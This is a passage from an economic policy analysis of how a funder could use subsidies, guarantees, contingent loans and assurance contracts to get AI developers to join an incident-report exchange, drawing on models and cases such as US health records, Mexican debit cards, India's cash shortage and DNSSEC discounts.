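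Secrecy can help in other circumstances. Heijmans describes a 2021 model by Halac and colleagues in which each participant sees only its own offer and does not know its place in the order. Identical participants then get identical offers, which would remove the complaint about unequal treatment.

The two schemes also make very different assumptions about what developers expect of one another. The worst case, in which each developer expects to be alone, seems too pessimistic for a small industry whose leading companies are already making joint plans. But Heijmans's result requires companies to follow a long chain of reasoning about one another's estimates, and to believe that the others will follow it too. It also assumes that they all decide once, at the same time. A payment of 1.5 might therefore be too small in practice.

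Real developers can watch one another and decide in sequence. If the ten firms decided one after another, in public, with no option to withdraw, and each knew the others' costs and benefits, they would need no subsidy. The first firm would join because it could predict that the second would, the second because it could predict the same of the third, and so on until all ten had joined. Developers cannot be that sure of one another, and they can resign from an exchange, but public commitments for a fixed term would bring them closer to this case and reduce the subsidy they need.

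A funder also has to know what membership costs, and much of the cost of sharing incident reports is legal and reputational exposure. Suppose this exposure adds 2 to each firm's cost. Each of the ten firms would still gain 1 if all of them joined, but the total divide-and-conquer payments would rise from 21 to 36. If the funder doesn't know about the extra cost and offers the first firm only 6, that firm would lose 2 by joining alone, so the later firms can no longer count on it to join. Legal protection that removed the exposure would save the funder 15 and would probably persuade a worried general counsel more easily than a payment would.

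Finally, a company could take the money, join and report nothing. In Heijmans's main model, the funder can see whether a firm has done what it is paid to do. He also considers a case in which nobody can observe effort, so the funder can reward firms only if the whole project succeeds. Suppose that ten firms each have to spend 1 on finding and writing up incidents, and that the chance of success rises from zero to certainty as more of them do so. Each firm's effort then adds an average of 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so the reward for success must be 10 per firm to make the effort worthwhile. The funder would pay 100 for work that costs 10, so checking each firm's reports and paying for those is much cheaper.

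### How long to pay

A funder can use Weber's model to work out how long a subsidy should last. In the example where the cost is 1.2 and the network effect is 1.5, the critical mass is 40 per cent. The funder starts from an empty network and pays every current user a constant subsidy u until adoption reaches that level.

With the subsidy, the share of the population that wants to be in is

s(x) = u − 0.2 + 1.5x

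up to a maximum of 1. Adoption grows at a speed of γ·(s(x) − x), where γ measures how often people reconsider. At any moment the funder is paying u to a share x of the population. Dividing this spending by the speed of growth and adding it up from 0 to 40 per cent gives the total cost J:

γJ = ∫₀^0.4 u·x / (s(x) − x) dx

For a subsidy of 0.5, s(x) − x is 0.3 + 0.5x, and the integral is 0.094. The table shows results for three constant subsidies and one that falls as adoption rises. Time is in units of the average wait before a user reconsiders.

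| Subsidy | Time to reach 40% | Cost (γJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.133 |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.087 |

If there are 100 potential users who reconsider once a year on average, and one unit of value is $1 million a year, the three constant subsidies cost about $10.8 million, $9.4 million and $13.3 million.

The subsidy of 0.3 is expensive because adoption is slow. At the start, only 10 per cent of the population wants to join, compared with 30 per cent at a subsidy of 0.5, so the funder supports users for more than twice as long. The subsidy of 1.2 makes the service free, and everybody wants it from the beginning. But as the network grows, a smaller payment would keep everybody interested. By the time adoption reaches 40 per cent, 0.6 would be enough, so half of each payment is wasted. The cheapest constant subsidy is about 0.65,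 although its cost of 0.090 is only slightly lower than the cost at 0.5. A constant subsidy of 0.2 or less attracts nobody to an empty network, however long it lasts.

The falling subsidy pays 1.2 − 1.5x, just enough to keep the least keen user interested. Adoption grows as fast as it does with the free service, and the subsidy costs about a third less. Weber does not claim that this is the cheapest plan. Because the payment would need constant adjustment, he proposes changing it only at a few preset levels of adoption. In his fictional town of 1,000 people, the managers choose a scheme with three payment levels, which they expect to take about three weeks and cost $600 to $800.

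Stopping the subsidy at exactly 40 per cent adoption would be risky, because the organiser has only an estimate of the threshold. If the true threshold were 45 per cent, a funder that stopped at 40 would lose everything it had spent. Continuing the subsidy of 0.5 until adoption reaches 50 per cent raises the cost by nearly half, from 0.094 to 0.137. In a network of ten developers, the extra ten percentage points equal one firm.

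Weber's users respond only to the current size of the network. Developers would also think about future payments. They have a reason to join early if they expect the subsidy to fall as others join, but a reason to wait if they think the funder will improve its offer to holdouts. The funder should therefore publish its payment schedule in advance and keep to it.

### Which side to pay

An evaluation standard has to attract developers, evaluators and users of the results, such as insurers, at the same time. *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) studies intermediaries that face this problem with two groups. One strategy is to apply divide and conquer to groups instead of single firms. The intermediary subsidises one group so that it joins whether or not the other does, then recovers the money from the other group, which now has a reason to join.

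*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) showed that how a platform divides its charges between its two sides affects how much they use it, even if the total stays the same. A platform may therefore benefit from permanently losing money on one side.

Suppose there are ten developers and 20 organisations that could use the results. Taking the test costs a developer 6 and brings it 0.5 for each organisation that accepts the result. Accepting results costs an organisation 1, for new procedures and contract terms, and brings it 0.4 for each developer tested. If everyone takes part, each developer gains 4 and each organisation gains 3, but nobody gains by going first.

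The funder could pay the developers 6 each, or 60 in all, and the users would then join without payment. Or it could pay the users 1 each, or 20 in all, which would be enough to bring in the developers unpaid. Paying the users costs a third as much and avoids giving money to rich companies. The funder could also recover its 20 by charging the developers a testing fee, since each would pay up to 4.

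Accepting a test result probably costs an insurer much less than opening an unreleased model to testers costs a developer. An insurer could take a subsidy and then ignore the results, so payment should depend on evidence that it uses them, such as a policy whose price depends on the test.

Evaluators are a separate case because much of their cost comes from retraining staff and replacing their own methods. They pay most of this only once, so a one-off grant suits them better than a continuing subsidy. They also need developers whose systems they can test and customers for the results, so funding evaluators alone could leave trained testers without work.

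### Subsidies, audits and fines

Governments can also require safety measures or punish failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares these approaches in a theoretical model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies that use the language model in customer chatbots. An agency loses money if its chatbot does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice. Both the supplier and the agencies can make this less likely by paying for more safety training.

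The supplier does not bear the cost of accidents. It benefits from a safer model only by negotiating higher fees, which give it part of what the agencies gain. It may therefore invest too little, even though the agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each is trying to get ahead of the others.

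| Measure | Total investment in safety | Profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level, enforced by audits | Same or higher | Lower if the rule is strict | Administrative costs |
| Higher fines for accidents | Higher | Lower | No extra funds |
| Subsidies for safety work | Higher if the right party gets them | Higher | Needed |

A moderate requirement on the supplier can raise the industry's combined profit because it partly offsets the supplier's underinvestment. Very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market or lead the agencies to give up the model. An earlier analysis by Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules can backfire by reducing investment. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to how the two analyses treat costs, competition and bargaining.

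The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Suppose each agency wants 10 units of safety training in total, and the supplier provides 4, leaving the agency to add 6. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 6, the agency adds only 4, and the model is no safer. A subsidy to the agencies would work better here, because it makes them aim for a higher total. If the supplier already provides so much that the agencies add nothing, only a subsidy to the supplier increases safety.

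Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the comparison is mainly about everyday failures. The model also has no critical mass, because one agency's safety spending does not depend on what the others spend. Its subsidies correct an ordinary externality and would have to continue indefinitely.

A requirement to join would probably compare more favourably for an incident exchange. If the law made all ten developers join, each would gain 3 a year without the government paying any of them, though it would still have to make sure they reported honestly. Higher fines for accidents could make the exchange harder to start, because a developer that described an accident to its competitors would be creating evidence for the regulator.

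## What subsidies achieved in health records, payments, vehicles and internet security

In Weber's model, a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect on a network's size only if it takes the network past its critical mass. Governments and internet registries have tried such subsidies in several fields, and researchers have measured the effects. The subsidies usually raised the number of adopters but were much less successful at getting adopters to do things they weren't paid to do.

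### Health records in the United States

Electronic health records help a hospital's doctors find a patient's history even if no other hospital has them, but they are more useful when hospitals can send records to one another. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 paid US hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the payments to acute care hospitals at $21 billion, while AONL (2017), an association of nurse leaders, gives $27 billion for the whole programme, which also covered other providers.

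The health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with 851 that could not, using the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey for 2008 to 2015. According to HealthExec, they counted a hospital as an adopter if it had at least a basic system. The table shows their main result, the average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records, as reported in University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

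| Hospitals | Before the payments | After the payments began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, and the change at ineligible hospitals suggests how much it would have sped up without the programme. The increase at eligible hospitals was larger by about 8 percentage points a year, and this difference can be attributed to the programme.

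Over the five years from 2011 to 2015 this adds up to about 39 points, or roughly 1,660 extra hospitals. Dividing $21 billion by that number gives $12 million to $13 million per extra hospital, compared with an average payment of about $5 million per eligible hospital. This rough calculation shows how expensive it is to pay everyone when many would have adopted without help. *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*, by Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues (2013), raised this concern while the programme was running. They argued that the network benefits would appear only if the payments brought in new adopters rather than just rewarding hospitals that already had electronic records.

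The comparison is imperfect because ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, do different work and almost none of them were adopting records before the Act. They might not have followed the same path as acute care hospitals without it. The Act also set lower Medicare payments for late adopters from 2015, so the result reflects both a subsidy and a penalty. If adoption by eligible hospitals encouraged the ineligible ones, the true effect was larger than 8 points. Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large difference.

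It is harder to say whether the money was well spent. Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress (2017) that it might not feel well spent yet, given the systems' many problems, but that she expected it would within a decade.

The exchange of records went less well. Regional health information exchanges are organisations that pass patient data between hospitals, clinics and laboratories with different owners. HITECH also gave the states more than $500 million in grants to develop exchange, and most of that money ran out in 2014. In *The Number of Health Information Exchange Efforts Is Declining* (2016), Adler-Milstein, Lin and Jha counted 106 operating exchanges in 2014, down from 119 two years earlier. Only about half of the 106 described themselves as financially viable. In the earlier survey, about three-quarters had reported difficulty finding a business model that could outlast their grants.

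These surveys have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many exchanges would have existed without the grants. Some exchanges may also have closed because they merged or because software companies began to offer the same service. Still, the contrast with the record systems makes sense, because a hospital gets much of the benefit of a record system by itself but gets little from an exchange until its neighbours take part. Sharing records can also make it easier for patients to go to a competitor.

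An AI developer's internal incident log is like the hospital's record system. A grant for better logging would probably improve the logs, but the developer could still keep them to itself. A funder that wants an exchange of incident reports should therefore pay for reports that other members receive.

### Bank transfers and the cost of setting up

The Automated Clearing House is a US network for electronic transfers between bank accounts. Employers use it to pay wages and households use it to pay regular bills. Both banks and both customers have to take part in a transfer, so each one's decision to use the network affects the others.

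Banks in the same town may adopt a technology together because they influence one another or because they have similar customers. Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2002), in *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, used three methods to separate these explanations. In one, they studied small local branches of large banks. A distant head office probably decides for such a branch with little regard for the local market, so if local competitors adopt after the branch does, the network effect is a likely reason. Gowrisankaran and Stavins concluded that network effects were moderately large.

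*Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry* (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, 2006) modeled the decisions of banks and customers together. Most of the obstacle to adoption was the fixed cost to customers. The results suggested that moderate subsidies to customers and larger ones to banks could increase welfare significantly. Banks may warrant larger subsidies because a bank that joins opens the network to all its customers, while a customer adds only its own transfers.

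The 2003 version of the paper estimated that the ideal number of transfers was about 16 per cent higher than the actual number. That gap is modest, so a network can have clear network effects without being stuck near zero use. A funder that finds a modest gap and high set-up costs needs to offer a grant for set-up, and has little use for an elaborate scheme to change what adopters expect of one another. Nobody paid the subsidies in the model, so these results depend on its assumptions about how banks and customers would respond.

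### Debit cards in Mexico

Mexico provides better evidence of a coordination failure, because the government changed only one side of a market. Between 2009 and 2012 it gave about one million debit cards to poor households that already received cash transfers through Prospera, a large welfare programme. *Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins, 2024) studies how shops and other consumers responded.

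The government mainly wanted to save recipients a trip to the bank. They had been withdrawing their money from a teller at a state bank, and the typical urban recipient lived nearly five kilometres from a branch. The transfers did not increase. Officials did not expect many people to use the cards in shops, but about 35 per cent did so almost immediately, according to the 2022 version of the study, and 47 per cent did after three years.

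All recipients in a town got their cards at the same time, usually within a week. In the median town this raised the share of households with a card from 36 to 54 per cent. The number of corner shops with card terminals rose by 3 per cent in the first two months and by 18 per cent within two years. Supermarkets did not respond because nearly all of them already took cards.

The increase in terminals then encouraged people outside the programme to get cards. The number of cards from other banks had risen by 19 per cent after about six months and by 28 per cent after two years. Other consumers got cards faster where corner shops had been quick to install terminals. Among recipients and other consumers together, card ownership in the median town rose from 36 to 63 per cent in a year. Higgins notes that a similar increase took about six years in both China and the United States without such a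 push.

The government introduced the cards in different towns at different times, so Higgins could compare towns that had them with towns still waiting. This comparison is valid only if the order was unrelated to how the towns were already developing. He tested 40 town characteristics and found that two were related to the order, which is about what chance would produce. The results apply to the 259 urban areas, out of 630, that the government chose because they had enough cash machines. A push might achieve less in places without enough cash machines.

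Taking cards was financially risky for corner shops. One large bank charged $23 for a terminal and $27 a month to any shop with less than $2,000 a month in card sales, and about 95 per cent of corner shops would have had to pay these fees. The monthly fees would have taken about 3 per cent of the typical shop's total sales. Some owners also feared that the records would help the government to tax them, which is similar to an AI developer's fear that incident reports will reach a plaintiff.

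The subsidy seems to have helped corner shops. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that their sales rose by 6 per cent and their profits by 19 per cent. Much of the increase in sales came from supermarkets, which lost about as much in sales as the corner shops gained. A subsidy can therefore help the firms it reaches without increasing the industry's total sales.

In 2022 Higgins surveyed 1,760 corner shop owners in towns that had not received the cards. Only 11 to 16 per cent expected terminals to raise profits by more than terminals had in the towns with cards. He sees this as evidence of a coordination failure, since owners had little reason to buy a terminal before customers had cards. But the owners also seem to have underestimated how many new customers a terminal would attract, even at existing levels of card ownership. Better information could have corrected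 that mistake without handing out cards. This strengthens the case for a pilot with old incident reports before a funder decides how much to pay developers.

### India's cash shortage

Mexico's recipients kept their cards, so the study cannot show whether a temporary push would have had the same effect. An unintended cash shortage in India comes closer to answering that. In November 2016 the government abruptly cancelled the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4 per cent of the currency in circulation by value. Banks couldn't replace them quickly enough, and the amount of cash in circulation fell by almost half that month. Supplies were roughly back to normal by February 2017.

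Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, followed shops that accepted payments through India's leading mobile wallet. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. This makes the case useful for studying coordination, because set-up costs can explain little of the earlier lack of interest. The number of transactions rose by more than 150 per cent in the first week of the cash shortage, then grew by about 100 per cent a week for the first month. Users did not leave when cash returned.

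National figures alone could not show that the shortage caused this, since the government was also promoting digital payments. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared districts. Certain bank branches distributed the new notes, and the shortage was worse in districts where the banks with such branches held a small share of deposits. Those districts had a larger and more lasting increase in the number of shops using the wallet. New shops also continued to join at a faster rate after cash had returned. If people had only kept a habit from the shortage, the number of users would have stayed high, but new shops would have had less reason to keep joining.

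Districts near cities where many shops already used the wallet responded more strongly to the push, both immediately and in the long run. A brief push is unlikely to have lasting effects where hardly anyone has adopted the system, because the network may still be below its critical mass when the push ends. It can therefore widen the gap between places with high and low initial adoption.

Crouzet and colleagues also fitted a model to the data. They estimate that without the network effect, adoption after the shortage would have been about 45 per cent lower and falling. They also simulated a shortage of the same total size that started about half as severe and faded half as quickly. Long-run adoption was about 20 per cent higher, and the districts differed less. In Weber's model, too, a medium-sized subsidy cost less than a large, short one.

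The same shortage affected debit cards differently. Cardholders used their cards more, but the number of new cards did not clearly rise. Shops had to pay for card terminals and fees, while the wallet was free, so a temporary push may be more effective if joining is already cheap.

The shortage was not a subsidy, and it did serious economic harm. Yadav and Das (2024), in *Digital payments in India*, found insufficient evidence that it increased the use of digital payments nationally. They measured the value of digital transactions as a percentage of the money supply, whereas Crouzet and colleagues counted shops using one wallet. Both results could be right, because many small shops can join a wallet without adding much to the total value of digital payments. The wallet data therefore support the claim that a temporary push can get a network growing, but not that it changes how most money moves.

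### Electric vehicles and chargers

Drivers are more willing to buy an electric car if public chargers are nearby, and companies are more willing to install chargers if there are cars to use them. A government can subsidise either the cars or the chargers. The United States gave buyers a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 per car.

*The Market for Electric Vehicles* (Li, Tong, Xing and Zhou, 2017) studied electric car sales and charger installations in 353 US metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2013. The tax credit for electric car buyers accounted for about 40 per cent of sales in that period. About 40 per cent of this increase came from feedback, as extra cars led to more chargers, which in turn led to more car sales. The study also estimated that the same money would have increased sales more than twice as much if the government had spent it on chargers.

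The usual explanation is that the first buyers of electric cars cared relatively little about the price, so many would have bought one without the credit. The most eager members of an incident exchange might likewise join without a subsidy.

In *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, Zhou and Li (2018) estimated that more than half of US metropolitan areas were below their critical mass or at risk of being stuck below it. They also estimated that a subsidy aimed at those areas would increase adoption much more than one that treated all areas alike. This and the Indian result suggest that a funder that wants lagging places to catch up has to spend more on them or support them for longer.

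Both sets of policy comparisons are simulations, because the government never tried the alternatives. They also describe a very young market, and later buyers probably cared more about price, which would make the tax credit more effective than it was in 2011.

### Signed domain names

The domain name system translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. An attacker who can forge the system's reply can send users to a fake site. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the system, adds digital signatures that expose forgeries. But somebody has to sign the domain and the user's internet provider has to check the signature, and either step is of little use if the other is rare.

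Other security protocols avoided this problem by being useful within a single organisation. Secure Shell, which encrypts remote logins, protected a company's staff as soon as the company installed it on its own computers. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined ways for security protocols to gain their first users, including starting with small groups that benefit by themselves, bundling the protocol with something people already want, coordinating adopters, and subsidies. Weber cites one of their examples, in which the US Department of Homeland Security paid for the development of open-source DNSSEC software. Free software makes signing cheaper, but domain owners must still wait for providers to check the signatures.

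Some national registries went further and paid for signing itself. A registry runs all the domains with a given ending, such as .se for Sweden or .nl for the Netherlands, and sells them through registrars, companies that deal with the public. In Sweden, a 2.5 per cent discount on signed domains had almost no effect, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). The registry then offered 5 per cent for any domain signed by the end of the year, and the number of signed domains rose from 4,000 to 172,000. The deadline may have contributed as well as the larger discount. Either way, the first offer illustrates Rohlfs's warning about half measures.

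By July 2017 about half of all Dutch and Swedish domains were signed with DNSSEC, compared with about 1 per cent of .com domains. The Dutch and Swedish registries had also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the difference does not prove that the discount was responsible. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) presents a more convincing comparison, from a study with colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology. A discount of a few per cent per domain is worth having only for a company that manages hundreds of thousands of domains. If the discount mattered, large operators should sign a much larger share of their domains than small operators do, but only where a discount exists.

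| Domains | Signed, large operators | Signed, small operators | Signing keys replaced as recommended, large operators | Signing keys replaced as recommended, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (discount) | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 39.4% |
| .se (discount) | 62.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 43.0% |
| .com (no discount) | 0.8% | 1.0% | not studied | not studied |

The last two columns show that the discount did not get large operators to replace their signing keys regularly. Most operators used short keys, which US government guidance recommends replacing every 90 days in case an attacker works them out. Large operators hardly ever did so, and most of the keys that were not replaced within 90 days never changed during the study, which lasted 14 months in Sweden and almost 18 in the Netherlands. The registries did not require regular replacement for the discount, and a mistake while changing keys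 can take customers' websites offline. Large operators did much better at things they had to set only once, such as key length.

Small operators that sign without much financial reward are probably unusually interested in security, while the discount attracted companies that were not, so the discount did not necessarily make anyone more careless. A signature with an old key is also better than none.

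Large Dutch and Swedish operators often signed their .com, .net and .org domains too, presumably because it was easier to treat all domains the same way. But for about half of these, they left out the record that links the signature to the rest of the system, so nobody could verify the signature and it was useless. The Dutch and Swedish registries paid for working signatures and got them, but nobody paid operators to add the missing record for other domains.

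SIDN Labs (2016), the research arm of the Dutch registry, had called the discount very successful in a presentation but listed the danger that "Money might outweigh quality". Van Rijswijk-Deij suggests stricter conditions for the discount and a newer type of key that is safe to leave in place for decades, which would remove the difficult task of replacing keys rather than subsidise it. In its later schemes for email security and a newer internet addressing system, SIDN Labs scanned every .nl domain once a month to check whether the settings were valid. It signed up 370 registrars, which managed 86 per cent of .nl domains, and adoption rose in the first six months.

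Domain owners also adopted signing faster than internet providers adopted checking. When 49 per cent of Dutch domains had signatures, only one in five Dutch internet providers supported DNSSEC, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). Banks had almost completely ignored it, even though they have reason to fear fake websites. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* reports that the telecoms company KPN turned on checking for all its customers, who made up 30 to 40 per cent of Dutch internet users. This closed much of the gap between signing and checking.

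Norway's domain registry introduced DNSSEC in late 2014 and gave registrars discounts for two years, along with free training and software. In December 2017 it made a final offer of 3 kroner per signed domain. More than half of Norwegian domains were signed, and the share stayed at that level after the discounts ended.

Norway's registrars may have kept signing domains simply because, once signing is automated, it costs almost nothing to continue and switching it off would take effort. Their continued signing therefore doesn't show that Norway had passed its critical mass. A network past that point should attract new adopters without payment, and there is little sign of that. Ten registrars held 98.4 per cent of Norway's signed domains in 2018. In the Netherlands, the signed share rose from about 36 per cent in December 2014 to 52 per cent in July 2017, but a later count by the registry put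 it at only 54 per cent. An engineer at the Dutch registry told SIDN that any growth without a discount seems to be a side effect of something else.

### From thousands of adopters to a dozen

The table leaves out bank transfers, because nobody paid the subsidies in that study.

| Case | What the push paid for or caused | What rose | What did not | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health records | Record systems, and grants for regional exchanges | Hospitals with electronic records | Exchanges that could support themselves | Record adoption was still rising in 2015, but the number of exchanges fell |
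| Mexican debit cards | Cards for poor households | Shops with terminals, other people's cards | Combined sales of corner shops and supermarkets | Still growing after two years, but recipients kept their cards |
| Indian cash shortage | A few months with little cash | Shops using a mobile wallet | New debit cards | Yes, mainly where the wallet already had users nearby |
| US electric cars | Tax credits for buyers | Car sales, and chargers as a result | Sales to buyers who ignored the price | Unknown, as the credit continued during the study |
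| Dutch and Swedish domains | Discounts on signed domains | Signed domains | Replacement of keys | Yes, with continued incentives |
| Norwegian domains | Temporary discounts and training | Signed domains | Signing outside a few large registrars | Yes, after the regular discounts ended |

We can infer very little about AI developers from the sizes of these effects. An 18 per cent increase in card terminals is an average over thousands of shops, some of which did nothing. Among ten developers, one refusal by an anchor member could matter more than several acceptances. Researchers also could not confidently measure the effect of a subsidy programme for AI developers, because they would have few developers to study and no obvious comparison group outside the programme.

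Five million dollars is a large sum for a small hospital, and a 5 per cent discount matters to a company that sells cheap domain names, but a leading AI developer could ignore both. Grants are more likely to influence smaller developers, evaluators and researchers, for whom staff time is a constraint.

Developers would also behave more strategically than most of these adopters. A corner shop in Mexico could reasonably take the number of card users in its town as given, because installing a terminal would barely change that number. A large developer knows that its decision affects whether the exchange survives, so it can hold out for better terms. It can also ask the other developers what they plan to do, which thousands of shopkeepers cannot do with each other.

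The domain-signing cases come closest, because a few companies made most of the decisions. Fourteen operators managed more than 80 per cent of the signed Dutch domains, and three managed more than 80 per cent of the Swedish ones. A registry that wanted better key management could have negotiated with those three directly. These companies made rapid adoption possible, but they also controlled its quality, and they did little more than the discount required. An exchange that paid developers for each incident report could likewise expect many short reports of minor failures and few of the long investigations that other developers would learn from.

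## Loans, guarantees and conditional pledges

The subsidies described so far go to adopters whether or not the network succeeds. If firms stay out of an incident exchange only because each fears being alone in it, a funder can instead promise to pay those that join if too few others do, and it may never have to pay. Such a promise should be judged by what a firm gets if it joins alone. In the exchange of ten identical developers, each member pays $6 million a year and gains $1 million a year from each other member's reports, so a firm that joins alone loses $6 million a year and the members of a group of seven break even.

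### Participants who are short of cash

An ordinary loan does not reduce a developer's fear of being the only one to join, because a developer that borrows 6 to join an empty exchange still owes 6 plus interest at the end of the year. A loan helps only a participant that expects to gain from joining but lacks the money, and the largest developers are not in that position.

Small evaluators, non-profits and start-ups often lack the cash to adopt a shared standard. Suppose an evaluator has to spend $3 million retraining its staff for a common test, and would then earn an extra $1 million a year for five years if the test caught on. A loan would let it make that investment, but if the test didn't catch on, the evaluator would owe $3 million with no extra income to repay it, which could close a small firm. The evaluator would therefore be wise to borrow only once the test was already spreading,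 when the standard needs less help.

An advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount of a product before anyone has produced it, fits this evaluator better. If the evaluator earns $100,000 above running costs on each test, a government agency that commits to buying 30 tests covers the whole $3 million, even if nobody else orders one. The agency could instead promise to buy only enough tests to bring total sales to 30, so that it pays less if the standard attracts other customers. Both versions depend on developers giving the evaluator access to their models, because otherwise there would be no tests to buy.

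Loans also suit thresholds that come from fixed costs. The US Rural Electrification Administration began lending for power lines in 1935. A line past ten farms costs little more than a line to the first of them, so a line needs a minimum number of customers to cover its cost. This threshold isn't a network effect, because electricity is just as useful to a farmer whose neighbours have none. A lender can estimate the threshold by counting the houses along the road.

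### Forgiving the loan or covering the loss

A borrower repays a contingent loan only if the network reaches a stated size. Suppose the funder lends each member of the exchange the 6 that joining costs and forgives the debt if fewer than seven firms join. A firm that joins alone then loses nothing. Under a guarantee, the funder lends nothing but promises to compensate members if too few others join. In an exchange of k members, it would pay each member the shortfall of 7 − k.

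| Members | Each nets with an ordinary loan | Each nets with a contingent loan | Lender loses | Each nets with a guarantee | Guarantor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −3 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The guarantee and the loan both make joining safe, and both are free if all ten firms join. The guarantor can lose at most 12, if three or four firms join, while the lender can lose 36. The divide-and-conquer subsidy for the same ten firms costs 21 even when it works.

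The contingent loan's size is a less serious defect than the strong incentive it gives six members to discourage a seventh firm from joining. In an exchange of six, each member nets 5 because it keeps the money, which is more than the 3 it would get in a full exchange. When a seventh firm joins, everyone's debt falls due and the six members' gain drops to zero.

The exchange may stay small even if no firm tries to keep it that way. Suppose the funder has slightly overestimated the exchange's value, and each member's reports are worth 0.9 instead of 1. The seventh firm would receive 5.4 and owe 6, so it stays out. The exchange stays at six members and the lender loses the full 36, although all ten firms would gain 2.1 each if they all joined. With the guarantee, the same mistake exposes a firm to a loss of at most 0.6. That might deter a nervous firm, but nobody profits from keeping the exchange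 small.

Gradual repayment removes the defect. If each member repays only as much as it has received from the others' reports, up to 6, it repays nothing when it is alone, 3 in an exchange of four and the full 6 in an exchange of seven. The lender loses the same amount that a guarantor would pay. This kind of loan suits a start-up that needs both the cash and the protection. A guarantee gives a rich developer the same protection with less paperwork.

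Under the current guarantee, a firm that expects no others to join is indifferent between joining and staying out. The funder can change this by promising each member a net gain of 0.5 whenever seven or fewer firms join. Every firm then gains by joining, no matter what the others do, and the most the funder might have to pay rises from 12 to 14.

An anchor member reduces the amount a guarantor might have to pay. In the variation where one large developer's reports are worth 4 to each of the other members, the guarantor could sign up that developer first and then cover every member's actual shortfall. The guarantor would owe at most 7, when only one other firm has joined.

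Payments that depend on success are a poor substitute. In the exchange, a bonus for success would make a full network more attractive, but a firm that ended up alone would still lose 6. Heijmans describes a 2020 model of such payments by Halac and colleagues, in which a firm raises money from investors and pays them only if the project succeeds. Under some conditions, the best contract in this model gives large investors a higher return per dollar than small ones.

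### Dybvig and Spatt's insurance

Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, studied choices in which each person either adopts something or does not. They saw a possible role for government because one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, explains that their solution is to insure adopters in case fewer people adopt than in that equilibrium. The insurance persuades everyone to adopt, so the shortfall does not happen and the insurer pays nothing.

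A promised payment can change what people do even if nobody ever receives it, as with deposit insurance. In the same year, Dybvig and Douglas Diamond published a model of bank runs in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. A promise to repay every depositor in full removes the reason to rush.

Dybvig and Spatt proposed a second scheme that raises adoption beyond the best equilibrium, to the level that would be best for society. Like other subsidies for benefits that adopters ignore, it costs money.

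The free version works only if firms believe the insurer will pay, the insurer can tell who has really adopted, the network is worth having, and the insurer knows roughly how many firms would join in the best case. Suppose four of the ten developers would not join an exchange of any size. The other six might join because of the guarantee, and the insurer would then pay them a total of 6 every year because no seventh developer would ever join.

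Park's paper deals with this last condition. He assumes that each firm knows how reluctant it is to join, while the organiser knows only how reluctance is distributed among firms. The number of firms willing to join then depends partly on chance, so the organiser cannot promise to pay only when that number falls below the best possible level.

His alternative is for every member to pay a fixed fee and for the organiser to split a fixed prize among the members, so each share is larger when there are fewer members. In the ten-developer exchange, a fee of 2 and a prize of 20 would work. A firm that joined alone would collect the whole prize and gain 12 overall. With four or five members, each would just break even, so a real organiser would set both amounts slightly higher. With ten members, the fees cover the prize and each firm gains 3, the same as if all ten had joined without the scheme.

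Park also works out what such a scheme costs on average when firms differ. Call the most reluctant firm that joins the marginal firm, and let V be what it expects to gain from joining without any help. To keep this firm in, the organiser has to give each member an average of −V. Therefore

expected cost = −V × expected number of members

In the largest equilibrium that could exist without help, the marginal firm is indifferent between adopting and not adopting, so its V is zero and the scheme costs nothing on average. Pushing adoption beyond that level brings in firms with a negative V, at the organiser's expense.

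An organiser that will launch only one exchange can rely less on the average. If seven firms joined at a fee of 2, the organiser would collect 14 and pay out 20. Firms would also pay the fee on top of the cost of membership, and the first to sign would have to trust that the prize existed.

### Pledges that bind only together

An assurance contract is another way to avoid a half-empty exchange. Each firm signs a pledge that binds it only if enough others sign it too. If the target is seven and only five firms sign, nobody owes anything and the organiser does not open the exchange.

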